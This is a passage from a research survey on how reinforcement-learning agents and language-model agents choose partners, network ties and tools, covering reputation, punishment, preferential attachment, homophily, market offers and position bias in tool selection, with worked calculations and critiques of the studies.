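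An agent could easily exploit a record of one move by cooperating once to attract a partner and then defecting. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out this weakness and use a running total instead. An agent's public reputation rises by 1 each time it cooperates and falls by 1 each time it defects. At the start of an episode, each agent picks a partner for ten games, and the chosen agent again can't refuse.

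After each game, agents can punish defectors or cooperators. In some populations, an agent can punish its own partner (direct punishment). In others, it can punish someone in a game between two other agents (third-party punishment), and some populations have both. Punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by 10 and the target's by 3. If the target defected, the punisher's reputation rises by 2 and it receives a reward of 7 in one version and 12 in the other, for a net loss of 3 or a net gain of 2. Punishing a cooperator lowers the punisher's reputation by 3.

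Every population learned to cooperate when punishing defectors brought a gain, but none did when it brought a loss, with or without partner selection. Agents could win the partners they wanted by building a good reputation, but this was not enough incentive to punish.

The failures seem to conflict with the earlier result from Anastassacos and colleagues, in which partner selection and a simpler record than reputation were enough for cooperation. Populations that don't learn to punish still have both selection and reputation. They may fail because agents chose partners once every ten games rather than before every game, or because exploration alone would make agents punish in about a tenth of cases, which lowers everyone's rewards. Population size is a less likely reason, since Dasgupta and Musolesi found similar behaviour with 5 to 30 agents when punishment was rewarded. They did not test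 selection without any punishment, so the cause remains unclear.

In the populations that did cooperate, selection raised cooperation somewhat when agents punished their own partners, but slightly slowed learning when third parties could punish. Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated most but had the lowest total reward, because they never stopped punishing cooperators.

### The right to leave

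Agents that can't choose a partner in advance may still be able to leave a bad one. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when the option to leave makes cooperation advantageous. In their game, a player gets b if its partner cooperates, plus c if the player itself defects, with b > c > 0. Each agent learns how often to cooperate by policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. A fixed rule, rather than learning, determines when agents leave.

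| Rule | When a pair stays together | What agents learn on average |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-tat | Both cooperated | More cooperation, if agents differ enough |
| Reverse out-for-tat | Both defected | More cooperation, if agents differ enough |
| Always stay | Always | Defection |
| Always switch | Never | Defection |

The analysis is a mean-field model, which follows the distribution of behaviour in a large population rather than each agent. Suppose an agent plays two rounds under out-for-tat, and the others cooperate with different probabilities, with mean μ and variance Var. If the agent defects in the first round, it gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average. If it cooperates, it keeps its partner whenever that partner also cooperated. Partners who cooperated once are more likely to do so again, so its second partner cooperates with probability μ + Var on average.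 Cooperating in the first round therefore brings an expected gain of b × Var in the second. Since cooperation costs c in each of the two rounds, it pays on average only if

b × Var > 2c

If everyone cooperates half the time, the variance is zero, and leaving a partner is pointless because the next one will be the same. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the others 10%, the variance is 0.16. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the gain is 0.48 and the cost 0.2, so cooperation grows. The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so b must exceed 8c for cooperation to grow. Russell and colleagues mention only the weaker requirement that b exceed 4c. Reverse out-for-tat has the same condition, since trapping defectors with each other is as useful as keeping cooperators together.

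The condition is easier to meet in longer episodes, because a good partner is then worth more. The game of Anastassacos and colleagues corresponds to b = 3 and c = 1, which would fail the two-round condition. This suggests that their result might not hold if partnerships and reputations were short-lived, but it doesn't contradict the result, because their agents could pick partners and played more rounds.

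Even when the condition holds, the average dynamics do not lead to full cooperation. Chance also affects the outcome. Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents whose starting probabilities had a variance of 0.05, with b = 3 and c = 0.1. The gain from cooperating was then 0.15, less than the cost of 0.2, so the formula predicts that cooperation will decline at first. But the simulated populations split into a group of cooperators and a group of defectors. This is probably because learning from a few random games makes the agents' probabilities diverge, which creates variance. When all agents started at 50%, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a group of cooperators.

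### When free choice leads to cooperation

Whether free partner choice produces cooperation depends on what agents know, what they can refuse and how they learn.

Agents need some evidence of past behavior, but it doesn't have to be public. Russell and colleagues cite studies in which agents with no prior information about their opponents learned to stay with cooperators and leave defectors, and cooperation emerged. But without a public record, an agent has to risk at least one game with each new partner. Even complete and accurate reputations don't guarantee cooperation. Dasgupta and Musolesi assumed them, and their agents still defected when punishment was costly.

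The right to refuse is not strictly necessary for cooperation either, since Anastassacos and colleagues observed cooperation without it. But their agents faced no penalty for playing extra games, so being chosen often increased an agent's reward even when some of its partners were defectors.

*Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* reviews earlier work in which refusing partners helped either cooperators or defectors, depending on the structure of the population, the rules for choosing partners, and the penalties for rejected offers and for not playing. The effect also depends on what triggers a refusal. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022), always opting out can rescue cooperation in one-shot games, but that cooperation is unstable. Opting out in response to past defection works better, and even a small payoff for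 those who opt out was enough for almost full cooperation.

Finally, agents must explore enough to discover that cooperation benefits them, but not so much that they undermine it. When Anastassacos and colleagues lowered the exploration rate, the agents failed to reach cooperation even with twice as many episodes. When they raised it, the agents went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. Exploration leads defectors to cooperate by accident, which can start a change among them. It also leads cooperators to defect by accident, and every such defection hurts someone and may provoke retaliation.

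### Learning actions and ties together

Agents in these studies could change partners, but the researchers mostly measured how often the agents cooperated. In *Coevolutionary networks of reinforcement-learning agents*, Kianercy and Galstyan (2013) analysed which networks form when agents learn their moves and their ties at the same time. Each agent x divides a total weight of 1 among the others and gives agent y the share c_xy. The strength of a tie is c_xy × c_yx, so the tie has no effect unless both agents put weight on it. An agent plays the same move, or the same random mix of moves, against everyone.

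Without exploration, ties change according to

(rate of change of c_xy)/c_xy = r_xy − R_x

where r_xy is what x earns per unit of weight on y, and R_x is x's average payoff over all its ties. An agent therefore strengthens ties that pay better than its average and weakens the rest.

In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they defect. Suppose three agents, x, y and z, always defect and divide their weight equally. Each earns ½ × ½ × 2 = ½ from each of the other two, or 1 in total. No agent can gain by shifting weight alone, so this uniform network is a Nash equilibrium. But if x shifts its weight to 0.6 on y and 0.4 on z, then y earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per unit of weight on x and 0.5 × 2 = 1 per unit on z. So y shifts weight towards x, which raises x's return on y as well. The agents end up either as a pair with the third left out or as a star with one agent in the middle.

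The same happened in larger groups. In simulations without exploration, the agents formed separate stars, and small stars were more common than large ones. Agents also settled on a single move, even in games with an equilibrium where they randomize between moves. Learning led only to Nash equilibria, but many Nash equilibria were unstable. Above a critical rate of exploration, however, the uniform network became the only stable outcome.

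These agents form stars because they concentrate on partners who respond. In Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model, stars have an advantage because they keep paths short, but these agents gain nothing from indirect connections. Pairwise stability also doesn't fit them, because it considers adding or cutting one whole link, while these agents divide a fixed weight among their ties.

The empty network is always an equilibrium under Myerson's consent rule. It is less of a problem in this model because agents must put their weight somewhere. If x gives all its weight to y, y to z and z to x, no tie is mutual and no one plays. But x can start playing by shifting its weight to z, which has already chosen x. This cycle is therefore stable only if agents prefer not to play.

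Although these agents chose their ties, every agent with a mutual tie ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Their learning rule compares moves at the current ties, where defecting always earns 1 or 2 more than cooperating, and does not account for partners an agent might lose later. The agents of Anastassacos and colleagues, by contrast, valued a reward in the next round 99% as much as one in the current round. Partner choice can discourage defection only if agents consider how defecting affects their future partners.

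Agents can learn their actions and their links separately. In a method described in *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021), agents first learn their actions on a fixed network. Once the actions have settled, each agent adjusts its links to raise its own payoff, and the process repeats. This way, agents don't judge a link by a partner's behaviour while that behaviour is still changing.

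The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that Trivedi and Zha (2020) try to infer agents' unknown payoffs from a network the agents have already formed. In their model, each agent announces its intentions as a list of numbers, and these announcements determine which links form, much like the 0 and 1 signals in Myerson's game. The method assumes that the agents chose their links strategically, so a good fit to the data does not by itself test that assumption.

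Kianercy and Galstyan's results show why the payoffs may be hard to recover. The star is stable both in the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone defects, and in a coordination game, where everyone gains by choosing the same move. An observer who sees only the star can't tell which game produced it. Records of the agents' moves, or of how they shifted their ties after a change in payoffs, could help distinguish the two games.

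## How language-model agents choose partners

The reinforcement-learning agents in the previous two sections learned over thousands of rounds which links bring reward. A language model has learned from human text, which is full of examples of how people choose friends and colleagues, so it may follow human patterns even if nobody tells it how useful a partner is. Experiments on this question give agents different amounts of freedom. Some agents pick names from a list, some decide how much to communicate with candidates that a program selects, and some can contact anyone they like.

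### Picking from a list

Preferential attachment is the tendency of well-connected agents to attract more links. In its standard form, a newcomer picks each member with a probability proportional to that member's number of links. If four members have 7, 6, 4 and 2 links, the first has a 7 in 19 chance (37%) of being picked and the last a 2 in 19 chance (11%).

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics among Multi-LLMs*, tested whether agents prefer well-connected partners. They built networks of 200 agents by adding one agent at a time. Each new agent saw the existing links and chose whom to connect with. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all picked well-connected agents more often than random choice would. GPT-3.5 had the weakest preference, but it was stronger at a lower temperature, which makes the model's output less random. The preference persisted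 when the prompt described a school, a workplace or a community.

Papachristou and Yuan also fitted a power law, in which the share of agents with d links is proportional to d^−γ. With γ = 2, agents with ten times as many links are 100 times rarer, and with γ = 3 they are 1,000 times rarer, so a larger γ means fewer hubs. They interpret the larger γ of newer models as a stronger tendency to form hubs, but the larger γ in the school setting as a more even spread of links. Only the second interpretation fits the formula. The rate at which newcomers picked well-connected agents is therefore better evidence of hub formation than γ.

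A second pattern is triadic closure, the tendency to link to a partner's partners. The experiment started with 50 agents in two equal groups and linked half of the pairs within each group and a tenth of the pairs across groups. Two agents in the same group therefore shared about 6 partners on average, and two agents in different groups about 2.4. Each agent was told which partners it shared with each agent it was not yet linked to, and all models favoured candidates with more shared partners. The effect was even stronger in a random starting network without groups, so the groups did not cause it.

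To test for homophily, Papachristou and Yuan gave each of 50 agents a random hobby, favourite colour and location, with three options for each, and let it form up to five links. They measured the result with the assortativity coefficient

R = (e − b)/(1 − b)

where e is the share of links that join agents with the same attribute and b is the share expected by chance. With three equal groups, b is 1/3, so if 60% of links join similar agents, R is 0.4. It was positive for every attribute and every model.

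The balance between these patterns depended on the setting. In a real friendship network, the models gave more weight to similarity and shared acquaintances than to popularity. In a company network, agents playing employees often chose managers, who were unlike them. Human participants in a survey made similar choices. This resemblance is useful for simulating people, but we would also expect it from models that reproduce patterns in human text, regardless of a link's value to them.

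Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million partner choices from four models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3 Haiku. Their networks grew from 4 members to 1,500, and they repeated each experiment 30 times. In each prompt, the model was a new member of a growing social network and had one attribute, such as a gender. The prompt listed 10 or 50 randomly drawn members, each with a meaningless ID, a number of connections and the same kind of attribute. The model had to name exactly 2, 3 or 5 of them without explaining its choice.

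When the list showed only each member's number of connections, the models consistently preferred well-connected members. When it also showed an attribute, the network split into communities of similar members. Political orientation and religious practice divided the network most, while age and gender had more gradual effects. Members of one group also chose members of another more readily than the reverse.

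The program drew the candidates at random, so we can attribute the preference for popular members to the models' choices rather than to who appeared on the list.

However, the list contained at most two facts about each candidate, so a model had little else to base its choice on. A prompt that assigns an identity and describes a social network may also act as an instruction to imitate people. Since the models in both studies were not given information about what they would gain or lose from a link, the results support a grade no higher than a biased choice.

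### When weaker models become central

In the experiments of Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, agents choose partners for a task. In one task, each agent holds part of the evidence needed to answer a question. In the other, agents debate and then revise their answers. There are always two types of agent, which differ in their model or in the role their prompt gives them. The network starts with four unconnected agents and grows over 100 steps, each of which works as follows:

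1. A program, the administrator, selects pairs of senders and receivers. Some steps also add a new agent.
2. Each sender writes a message to persuade the receiver to connect.
3. The receiver decides how much communication to allow, as a budget of tokens, extra rounds and reasoning effort.
4. The administrator rescales these amounts so that every step adds the same total to the network.

The agents therefore choose how strong a link is, but not whom they meet.

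Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure an agent type's influence as the communication it sends divided by the communication it receives. When the types differed only in their model, the type with the stronger model usually had more influence. This was true of GPT-4.1 over GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash over Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B over Llama 3.1 8B, although the gap varied between tasks.

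Roles could reverse this. With the same model in both roles, agents prompted to explain answers had more influence than agents prompted to verify them. Proponents in a debate also had more influence than opponents, and comprehensive analysts had more than selective ones. When the researchers gave the stronger model to the less influential role in each pair, the weaker models still tended to be more central, which the paper calls a glass-ceiling effect. One plausible reason is that explainers' messages give receivers more usable information than verifiers' messages, whichever model writes them.

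The administrator also contributed to these gaps, because it showed prominent types more often. The probability that it selects type R is

π = (D_R + δN_R)/(D + δN)

where D is all communication so far, D_R is type R's part of it, N and N_R are the corresponding numbers of agents, and δ is a constant that gives less prominent agents a chance. The rule uses communication received when it selects receivers and communication sent when it selects senders.

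To see how much this can matter, suppose half the agents are explainers and receivers give an explainer's message 1.5 times the weight of a verifier's. If the administrator selects all senders equally often, explainers account for 60% of the communication sent. Now suppose that three quarters of a type's chance of selection comes from its share of communication and one quarter from its share of the population. If explainers send a share f of all communication, the two relations are

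π = 0.75f + 0.125 and f = 1.5π/(1.5π + 1 − π)

and f settles at about 80%. Without any preference among receivers, f would return to 50%. The selection rule therefore can't sustain a gap by itself, but it can make a moderate preference look like a strong one. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that exposure and the agents' decisions jointly shape the network. Running the same agents with equal exposure would show how much each contributes.

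They also prove that each type's share of communication converges to a fixed value, assuming the average dynamics have a single stable equilibrium. When fitted to the agents' decisions, a model based on this theory predicted how the shares changed over 100 steps, with a relative squared error of 10% for the GPT-4.1 pair and 13% for the Gemini pair.

To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers froze the finished networks and let the agents communicate for five rounds on each of 50 questions. When the central agents were the reliable ones, more agents answered correctly as the rounds went on and fewer stated falsehoods. When they were not, the opposite happened. The researchers also tested weakening the links from the dominant type of agent to the other type. Answers improved modestly when the dominant type was less reliable and got worse when it was more reliable. Because this test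 changed the links directly, it is good evidence that their strength affected the answers.

But every agent in these accuracy tests ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the tests show how accuracy depends on which role is at the centre, not how a weaker model there would affect it.

The popularity of stronger models suggests that receivers respond to the quality of the information, which would make their choices payoff-responsive. The popularity of explainers on weaker models fits a bias toward a certain kind of message at least as well. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because they never vary how much a correct answer is worth to the receiver or how much the receiver gives up for a link.

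### Free contact

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation in which agents have the most freedom. Fifty agents can post on a public feed, send private messages and join group workspaces. Each has a fixed persona (a description of the person it plays) and a memory it writes itself, but no task. An agent wakes when it receives a notification or after 30 minutes without activity, and can then write to anyone, read, or do nothing. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for a total of about 700 hours.

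In all ten worlds, agents contacted many others at first and then concentrated on a few. The table shows how a pair's state changed from one hour to the next. A pair counts as sustained after seven consecutive hours with contact.

| State of the pair | State an hour later | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In contact for less than seven hours | Silent | 56.5% |
| In contact for less than seven hours | Sustained | 4.2% |
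| Sustained | Sustained | 81.4% |
| Silent | In contact again | 1.4% |

At these rates, a pair in contact has about a 7% chance of becoming sustained before it falls silent, since 4.2/(4.2 + 56.5) = 0.07. A sustained pair stays that way for an average of 1/(1 − 0.814), or about 5.4 hours. If every silent pair had the same 1.4% chance of resuming contact each hour, more than a quarter would do so within a day, although Alisch and colleagues describe silence as close to permanent.

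Some pairs of agents became sustained in several worlds. Of the 1,225 possible pairs, about 81 became sustained in an average world. If all pairs were equally likely to become sustained, between three and four would be expected to do so in at least four of the ten worlds, but 23 did. Much of this excess is because some agents are more sociable than others. When the researchers kept each agent's number of partners and randomised who the partners were, the expected number rose to about 12. The remaining excess suggests that particular agents suited each other.

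Similarity explains little about how agents choose partners. Agents did not prefer others from their own region, and differences in personality did not predict which pairs lasted. Pairs with similar persona descriptions lasted only slightly more often. The tone of the first contact was a better predictor. The researchers measured tone by running each message through other language models and looking for internal activity associated with particular emotions and traits. Pairs that strongly expressed similar emotions lasted at 1.24 times the usual rate, and pairs that strongly expressed similar traits lasted at 1.30 times the usual rate. But tone did not improve predictions that already accounted for how much the two agents talked during that first contact.

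The weak homophily contrasts with the findings of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert. Alisch and colleagues suggest that agents choose partners by their attributes when a list shows those attributes, and by what potential partners say when they meet in conversation. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and attributes. Political orientation and religion had the largest effects in the list experiments, while the weak effects here concern region and personality. Testing the same agents with both a list and free contact would be a fairer comparison.

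### What failed to replicate

Alisch and colleagues repeated the simulation with other models and other sets of personas. The table shows how many sustained partners an agent had, out of a possible 49, and what share of its sustained contact was with its main partner. The first row is the original configuration.

| Model and personas | Worlds | Sustained partners per agent | Share with main partner |
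|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, Nemotron | 10 | 3.2 | 58% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Nemotron | 10 | 2.6 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5, PersonaHub | 5 | about 5 | 47% |
| Qwen3.5, Anthology | 5 | about 5 | 50% |
| Qwen3.5, Twin-2K-500 | 5 | 13 | 25% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Nemotron | 1 | 23 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Nemotron | 1 | 39 | 5% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average agent kept up contact with most of the population, so language-model agents do not always narrow their contacts to a few close partners. Reading another agent's post also counts as contact, so many of these links may involve little conversation.

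Particular pairs recurred more often than chance only in the original configuration. In ten worlds with Llama 4 Scout, no pair appeared in four or more worlds, although chance alone would produce about two such pairs. The three other persona collections showed no excess either, but five worlds were too few to detect an effect as large as the original one.

The effect of a first contact's tone also appeared in PersonaHub, Anthology and the single GLM world, but not in Twin-2K-500, Gemini or Llama 4 Scout. Results from a single world can be misleading. In the first Llama world, pairs with similar, strongly expressed emotions became sustained at 1.39 times the usual rate, but over ten worlds the figure was 1.04, indistinguishable from no effect.

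A separate experiment tested whether agents return to partners they remember. The researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but left their personas in place. In a run without the swap, Jacquelynn sent all its messages to one partner. With Leonard's memories, it sent 10% to that partner and 37% to Leonard's former partners. Leonard's main partner also stopped writing to Leonard and began writing to Jacquelynn. These results come from one swap over 24 hours. Across four such swaps, an agent's circle of partners moved on average about a third of the way towards that of the agent whose memories it received.

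An agent that returns to a remembered partner seems to be acting out of habit, which would make the choice biased. Its memory might also contain good reasons to value that partner, but these agents had no task, so there was no payoff to check those reasons against. Alisch and colleagues expect agents with a shared task or scarce resources to keep more links.

### Moltbook and the question of who is posting

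*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) analyses replies among 5,981 agents outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents. Agents replied to an average of 11.7 others, but the median agent replied to only one, so a small number of very active agents account for most of the links. Agents with many links tended to connect to agents with few, which gives the network a hub-and-spoke shape.

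Few of these links were mutual. Of the 63,246 pairs with at least one reply, about 6,900 replied in both directions, so if one agent replied to another, there was about a 20% chance that the other ever replied to it. This is below the 30% to 70% that *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* cites for some human networks, but close to the rate on Twitter, where *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a study that found only 22% of follower relationships were mutual. In the simulation of Alisch and colleagues, agents answered private messages at a much higher rate, 82%. The low rate on Moltbook may therefore be due more to its public threads than to language models.

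Attention is also very uneven. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member has almost everything. *Form Without Function* reports 0.935 for karma (the site's score for votes received) and 0.779 for posts, and describes this as more concentrated than on any human platform. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that the network has a normal number of links for its size but extreme values on other measures.

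Hubs on Moltbook may form because the site displays popular posts more often, so they don't show that the agents prefer popular partners. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert drew the candidate partners at random, which researchers can't do when they only observe a website.

It is also unclear who made the choices. A reply on Moltbook shows which account posted it, but not whether a language model decided to reply, its owner told it to, or a person used the account directly. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites a Reuters report from February 2026 that the security company Wiz had found a serious vulnerability in the site. Without independent evidence of who controlled the accounts, Moltbook records only the activity of accounts registered to agents. It can't support any of the four grades, because a link that a human dictated is assigned.

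### Markets and trust games

Payoffs are explicit when an agent shops for a customer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, developed mainly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. A customer might want particular Mexican dishes from a restaurant with free parking. The customer's agent does not know at first which businesses can meet the request or at what price.

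The best models came close to the highest possible total benefit, but only when search worked ideally, and their results fell sharply as the market grew. All models strongly favored the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. If three offers arrive, a first offer that is ten times as likely to win as each of the others would win 83% of the time, and one that is thirty times as likely would win 94% of the time.

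This is the clearest case of biased partner choice in these experiments, because the agents had a stated goal and the order in which offers arrived often influenced their choice more than that goal did. Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible if there is a penalty for waiting, so a further test should remove that penalty and swap the order of the same offers. If the bias persists, businesses have a reason to invest in response speed instead of quality.

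A trust game tests whether an agent relies on a partner that could exploit it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used a version in which an investor decides whether to invest while the other player decides whether to share the returns. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the other player 20. An investor that declines gets 6 if the other player would have shared and 4 otherwise. If it expects sharing with probability q, it should invest when

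10q > 6q + 4(1 − q)

that is, when q is above one half. The other player always earns more by keeping the returns, so an investor that considers the other's incentives declines.

All six models defected in the one-off version of this game and in three other social dilemmas. An investor's refusal could therefore reflect strategic reasoning or a fixed habit of defecting. How the models' behaviour changed with the rules is more informative. They cooperated most when they could sign contracts that specified payments for certain moves, or delegate their move to a mediator. They also cooperated in repeated play, but much less when partners changed between rounds.

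These results suggest that language models can consider incentives when choosing a move. They don't show that models choose partners this way, because Tewolde and colleagues assigned the partners, even in the version where agents could see a new partner's history. An agent that saw a bad record could defect but could not look for another partner.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) is a theoretical study of agents that choose a whole group. It bases a group's value on its members' benchmark scores and models the choice as a hedonic game, in which an agent's preferences depend only on who is in its own group. The model therefore can't represent competition between groups, such as when an agent avoids a good partner because other groups will keep that partner busy.

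### The link-and-effort game

Links have an explicit cost in a game that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToMPO*, used to test and train language models. In the basic version, agents first choose their links and then how much effort to invest. Agent *i* receives

πᵢ = αᵢxᵢ − ½xᵢ² + δ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ − c Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ

where xᵢ is its effort, αᵢ its productivity, Gᵢⱼ is 1 if it has a link to *j* and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of a link. The third term means that effort is more valuable when linked partners also work hard, and δ controls how much. Given its links, an agent does best by choosing xᵢ = αᵢ + δ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼxⱼ, and its payoff is then ½xᵢ² minus the cost of its links.

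The researchers scored compliance with the rules, strategic efficiency and cooperative outcome. Efficiency is

1 − ‖actual efforts − optimal efforts‖/‖optimal efforts‖

with a minimum of 0. The optimal efforts are those for the network the agents have formed, so the score takes the links as given, however bad they are.

One test setting shows the problem. It has eight identical agents with α = 1, δ = 0.05 and c = 0.2. Without links, each agent should invest 1 and gets 0.5. If all eight are linked, each should invest 1/(1 − 7 × 0.05) = 1.54 and gets 1.18 − 1.4 = −0.22. Both groups have a perfect efficiency score, although the linked group would be better off without links. No link is worth having in this setting. Even if the agents chose their efforts to maximise the total, a network would add at most 0.33 per link on average, less than the 0.4 that each link takes from its two agents combined.

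The scores from the first round of tests show the same gap. The table covers a link-and-effort game with limits on effort and a public goods game in which agents form groups and contribute to a common pot. The outcome is the agents' total payoff as a share of the best possible total.

| Model | Efficiency, link-and-effort | Outcome, link-and-effort | Efficiency, public goods | Outcome, public goods |
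|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.845 | 0.007 | 0.660 | 0.445 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.994 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.755 |
| o3 | 0.631 | 0.006 | 0.403 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.808 | 0.033 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

DeepSeek-V3's efforts were almost perfect for the network it was in, but the agents earned only 1% of what they could have. The efficiency score is also unreliable in the public goods game. With a multiplier of 1.5, an agent alone in its group gains 0.5 for each unit it contributes, so it should contribute the maximum of 1. The paper's formula instead gives an optimum of 1/3. In a third game, where effort had no upper limit, o3's outcome was 2.9 billion times the supposed maximum. Linked agents in that game can keep raising their efforts in response to each other, so the score mostly reflects how far they raised them.

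The researchers used ToMPO, a training method, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They first trained the model on o3's effort decisions and then rewarded it for choosing links that matched the network o3 agents had formed in the same situation. The reward for links did not include the payoff from the game, so the model learned to imitate o3's links whether or not they were profitable.

The trained model cooperated better than a version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In a variant with two effort decisions per round, its total payoff per round was 1.34, compared with 0.99 for the GRPO version. In the public goods game, it was 0.25, compared with 0.11. With eight agents, however, the trained model scored 0.03, below DeepSeek-V3's 0.11. Its efficiency was 0 in three of the four settings. The score doesn't measure the quality of the links, so we can't tell whether the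 model chose them well.

The settings differed in link cost, but also in the number of agents and other parameters, so the results don't show how cost alone affects the links. A search found no clean experiment in which language-model agents choose partners and only the link cost, or only a partner's incentives, changes.

The link-and-effort game could provide such a test. Suppose there are two agents, δ is 0.5, and the agent under test has a productivity of 1. The table shows what that agent would earn if both agents then chose their best efforts.

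| Link cost | Partner's productivity | Payoff with the link | Payoff without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

An agent that links in the first case and declines in the second responds to its own payoff. The third case tests whether the agent chooses strategically. The partner's productivity appears only in the partner's payoff, so it matters to the agent only because a less productive partner will invest less. The experimenter should announce the lower productivity before the partner invests anything, so that the agent has to predict how the partner will respond.

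The partner should also be a program that accepts every link but chooses its effort according to its own payoff. If it could refuse, the agent might expect a refusal and so lose nothing by offering a link it doesn't want. Because order had a strong effect in the market experiments, the test should offer several partners and shuffle their names and positions.

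## How language-model agents choose tools and data sources

A tool has no payoff of its own, so an agent that picks one doesn't have to predict how the tool will respond. But the tool's provider usually gains from each pick, and also writes the text that the agent reads before picking.

### What the model sees

The language model chooses from a list of tools supplied by its application. The list gives each tool's name, description and parameters (the inputs it accepts, such as an email's recipient, subject and body). The model also receives the name of the server that offers each tool and the order of the list. It never receives a tool's code, so it can't tell a reliable tool from an unreliable one unless the text reveals the difference.

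Tools that do the same job can take different parameters. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined listings for 367,174 MCP tools from five public registries. They found 169 tools named "send_email", with 78 different parameter lists among them.

### Choosing among equivalent tools

If several tools can do a job equally well, an unbiased model should pick each of them equally often. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five tools from an online marketplace. GPT-4 screened each group to check that its tools did the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and the researchers then checked the groups by hand. Each group had 100 requests that any of its tools could satisfy. The models answered every request five times, with the list of tools rotated so that each tool came first once.

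The researchers measured bias as the distance from an equal split:

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

where Pᵢ is the share of picks that went to tool *i*. If one tool gets 60% of the picks and the other four get 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. The same formula applied to places in the list measures position bias, and the average of the two is the combined score.

The combined scores ranged from 0.25 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. A model that always picked the same tool would score 0.8 for tool bias and 0 for position bias, and a model that always picked the first tool would score the reverse. Either model would have a combined score of 0.4, so 0.38 is a large bias. Models with no favourite tool in a group tended to choose by position. DeepSeek, for instance, scored 0.50 for position bias and 0.25 for tool bias.

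Most of the newer models favoured the same tools, which suggests a common cause. The best predictor of how often a tool was chosen was how closely its description resembled the request, but seven such features together explained only between 14% and 39% of the variation. Familiarity with a tool also affected the choice. When Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 3.5 million tokens of text about one tool, that tool's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% it would get if every tool were chosen equally often.

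Their remedy is to have a small language model list the tools that can do the job and a program pick one of them at random. This reduced GPT-4.1 mini's combined score from 0.38 to 0.09. In a separate test, 99.6% of the tools the small model listed were suitable, but the lists left out about 11% of the suitable tools. Random selection makes sense only if the suitable tools are equally good. If one tool succeeds 95% of the time and another 75%, choosing randomly between them succeeds 85% of the time, and an agent that knew their success rates could do better.

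### Which part of a listing matters

Li and colleagues tested the parts of a listing one at a time. They used five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, reporting a software problem, and proposing a change to the software's code. For each task, they prepared two versions of the server name, the tool name, the description and the parameter list. They then gave each model a choice of two, three or five tools that differed in only one of these parts. The five models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus.

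To separate the effect of the text from that of position, the researchers used a conditional logit model, which gives each tool a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

Pr(tool *i*) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool *i* has one version of the text and 0 if it has the other, β is the advantage of the version coded 1, and γᵢ is the advantage of position *i* over the last position. The version coded 1 is the more common one for names and parameter lists, and the fuller one for descriptions.

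Parameter lists had the largest clear effect in 19 of 30 combinations of model and task. (There are 30 because the researchers worded the requests for code changes in two ways.) The median size of the clear effects was 3.82 for parameter lists and 1.48 for server names. If two tools differ only in their parameter lists and position has no effect, a β of 3.82 means that the model picks the favoured tool with probability

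exp(3.82) / (exp(3.82) + 1) = 45.6 / 46.6 = 0.98

A β of 1.48 gives a probability of 81%. A strong enough position effect can reverse either preference. If the tool listed first has an advantage of γ = 5 and the tool with the favoured parameter list comes second, the probability of choosing the second tool falls from 98% to 24%.

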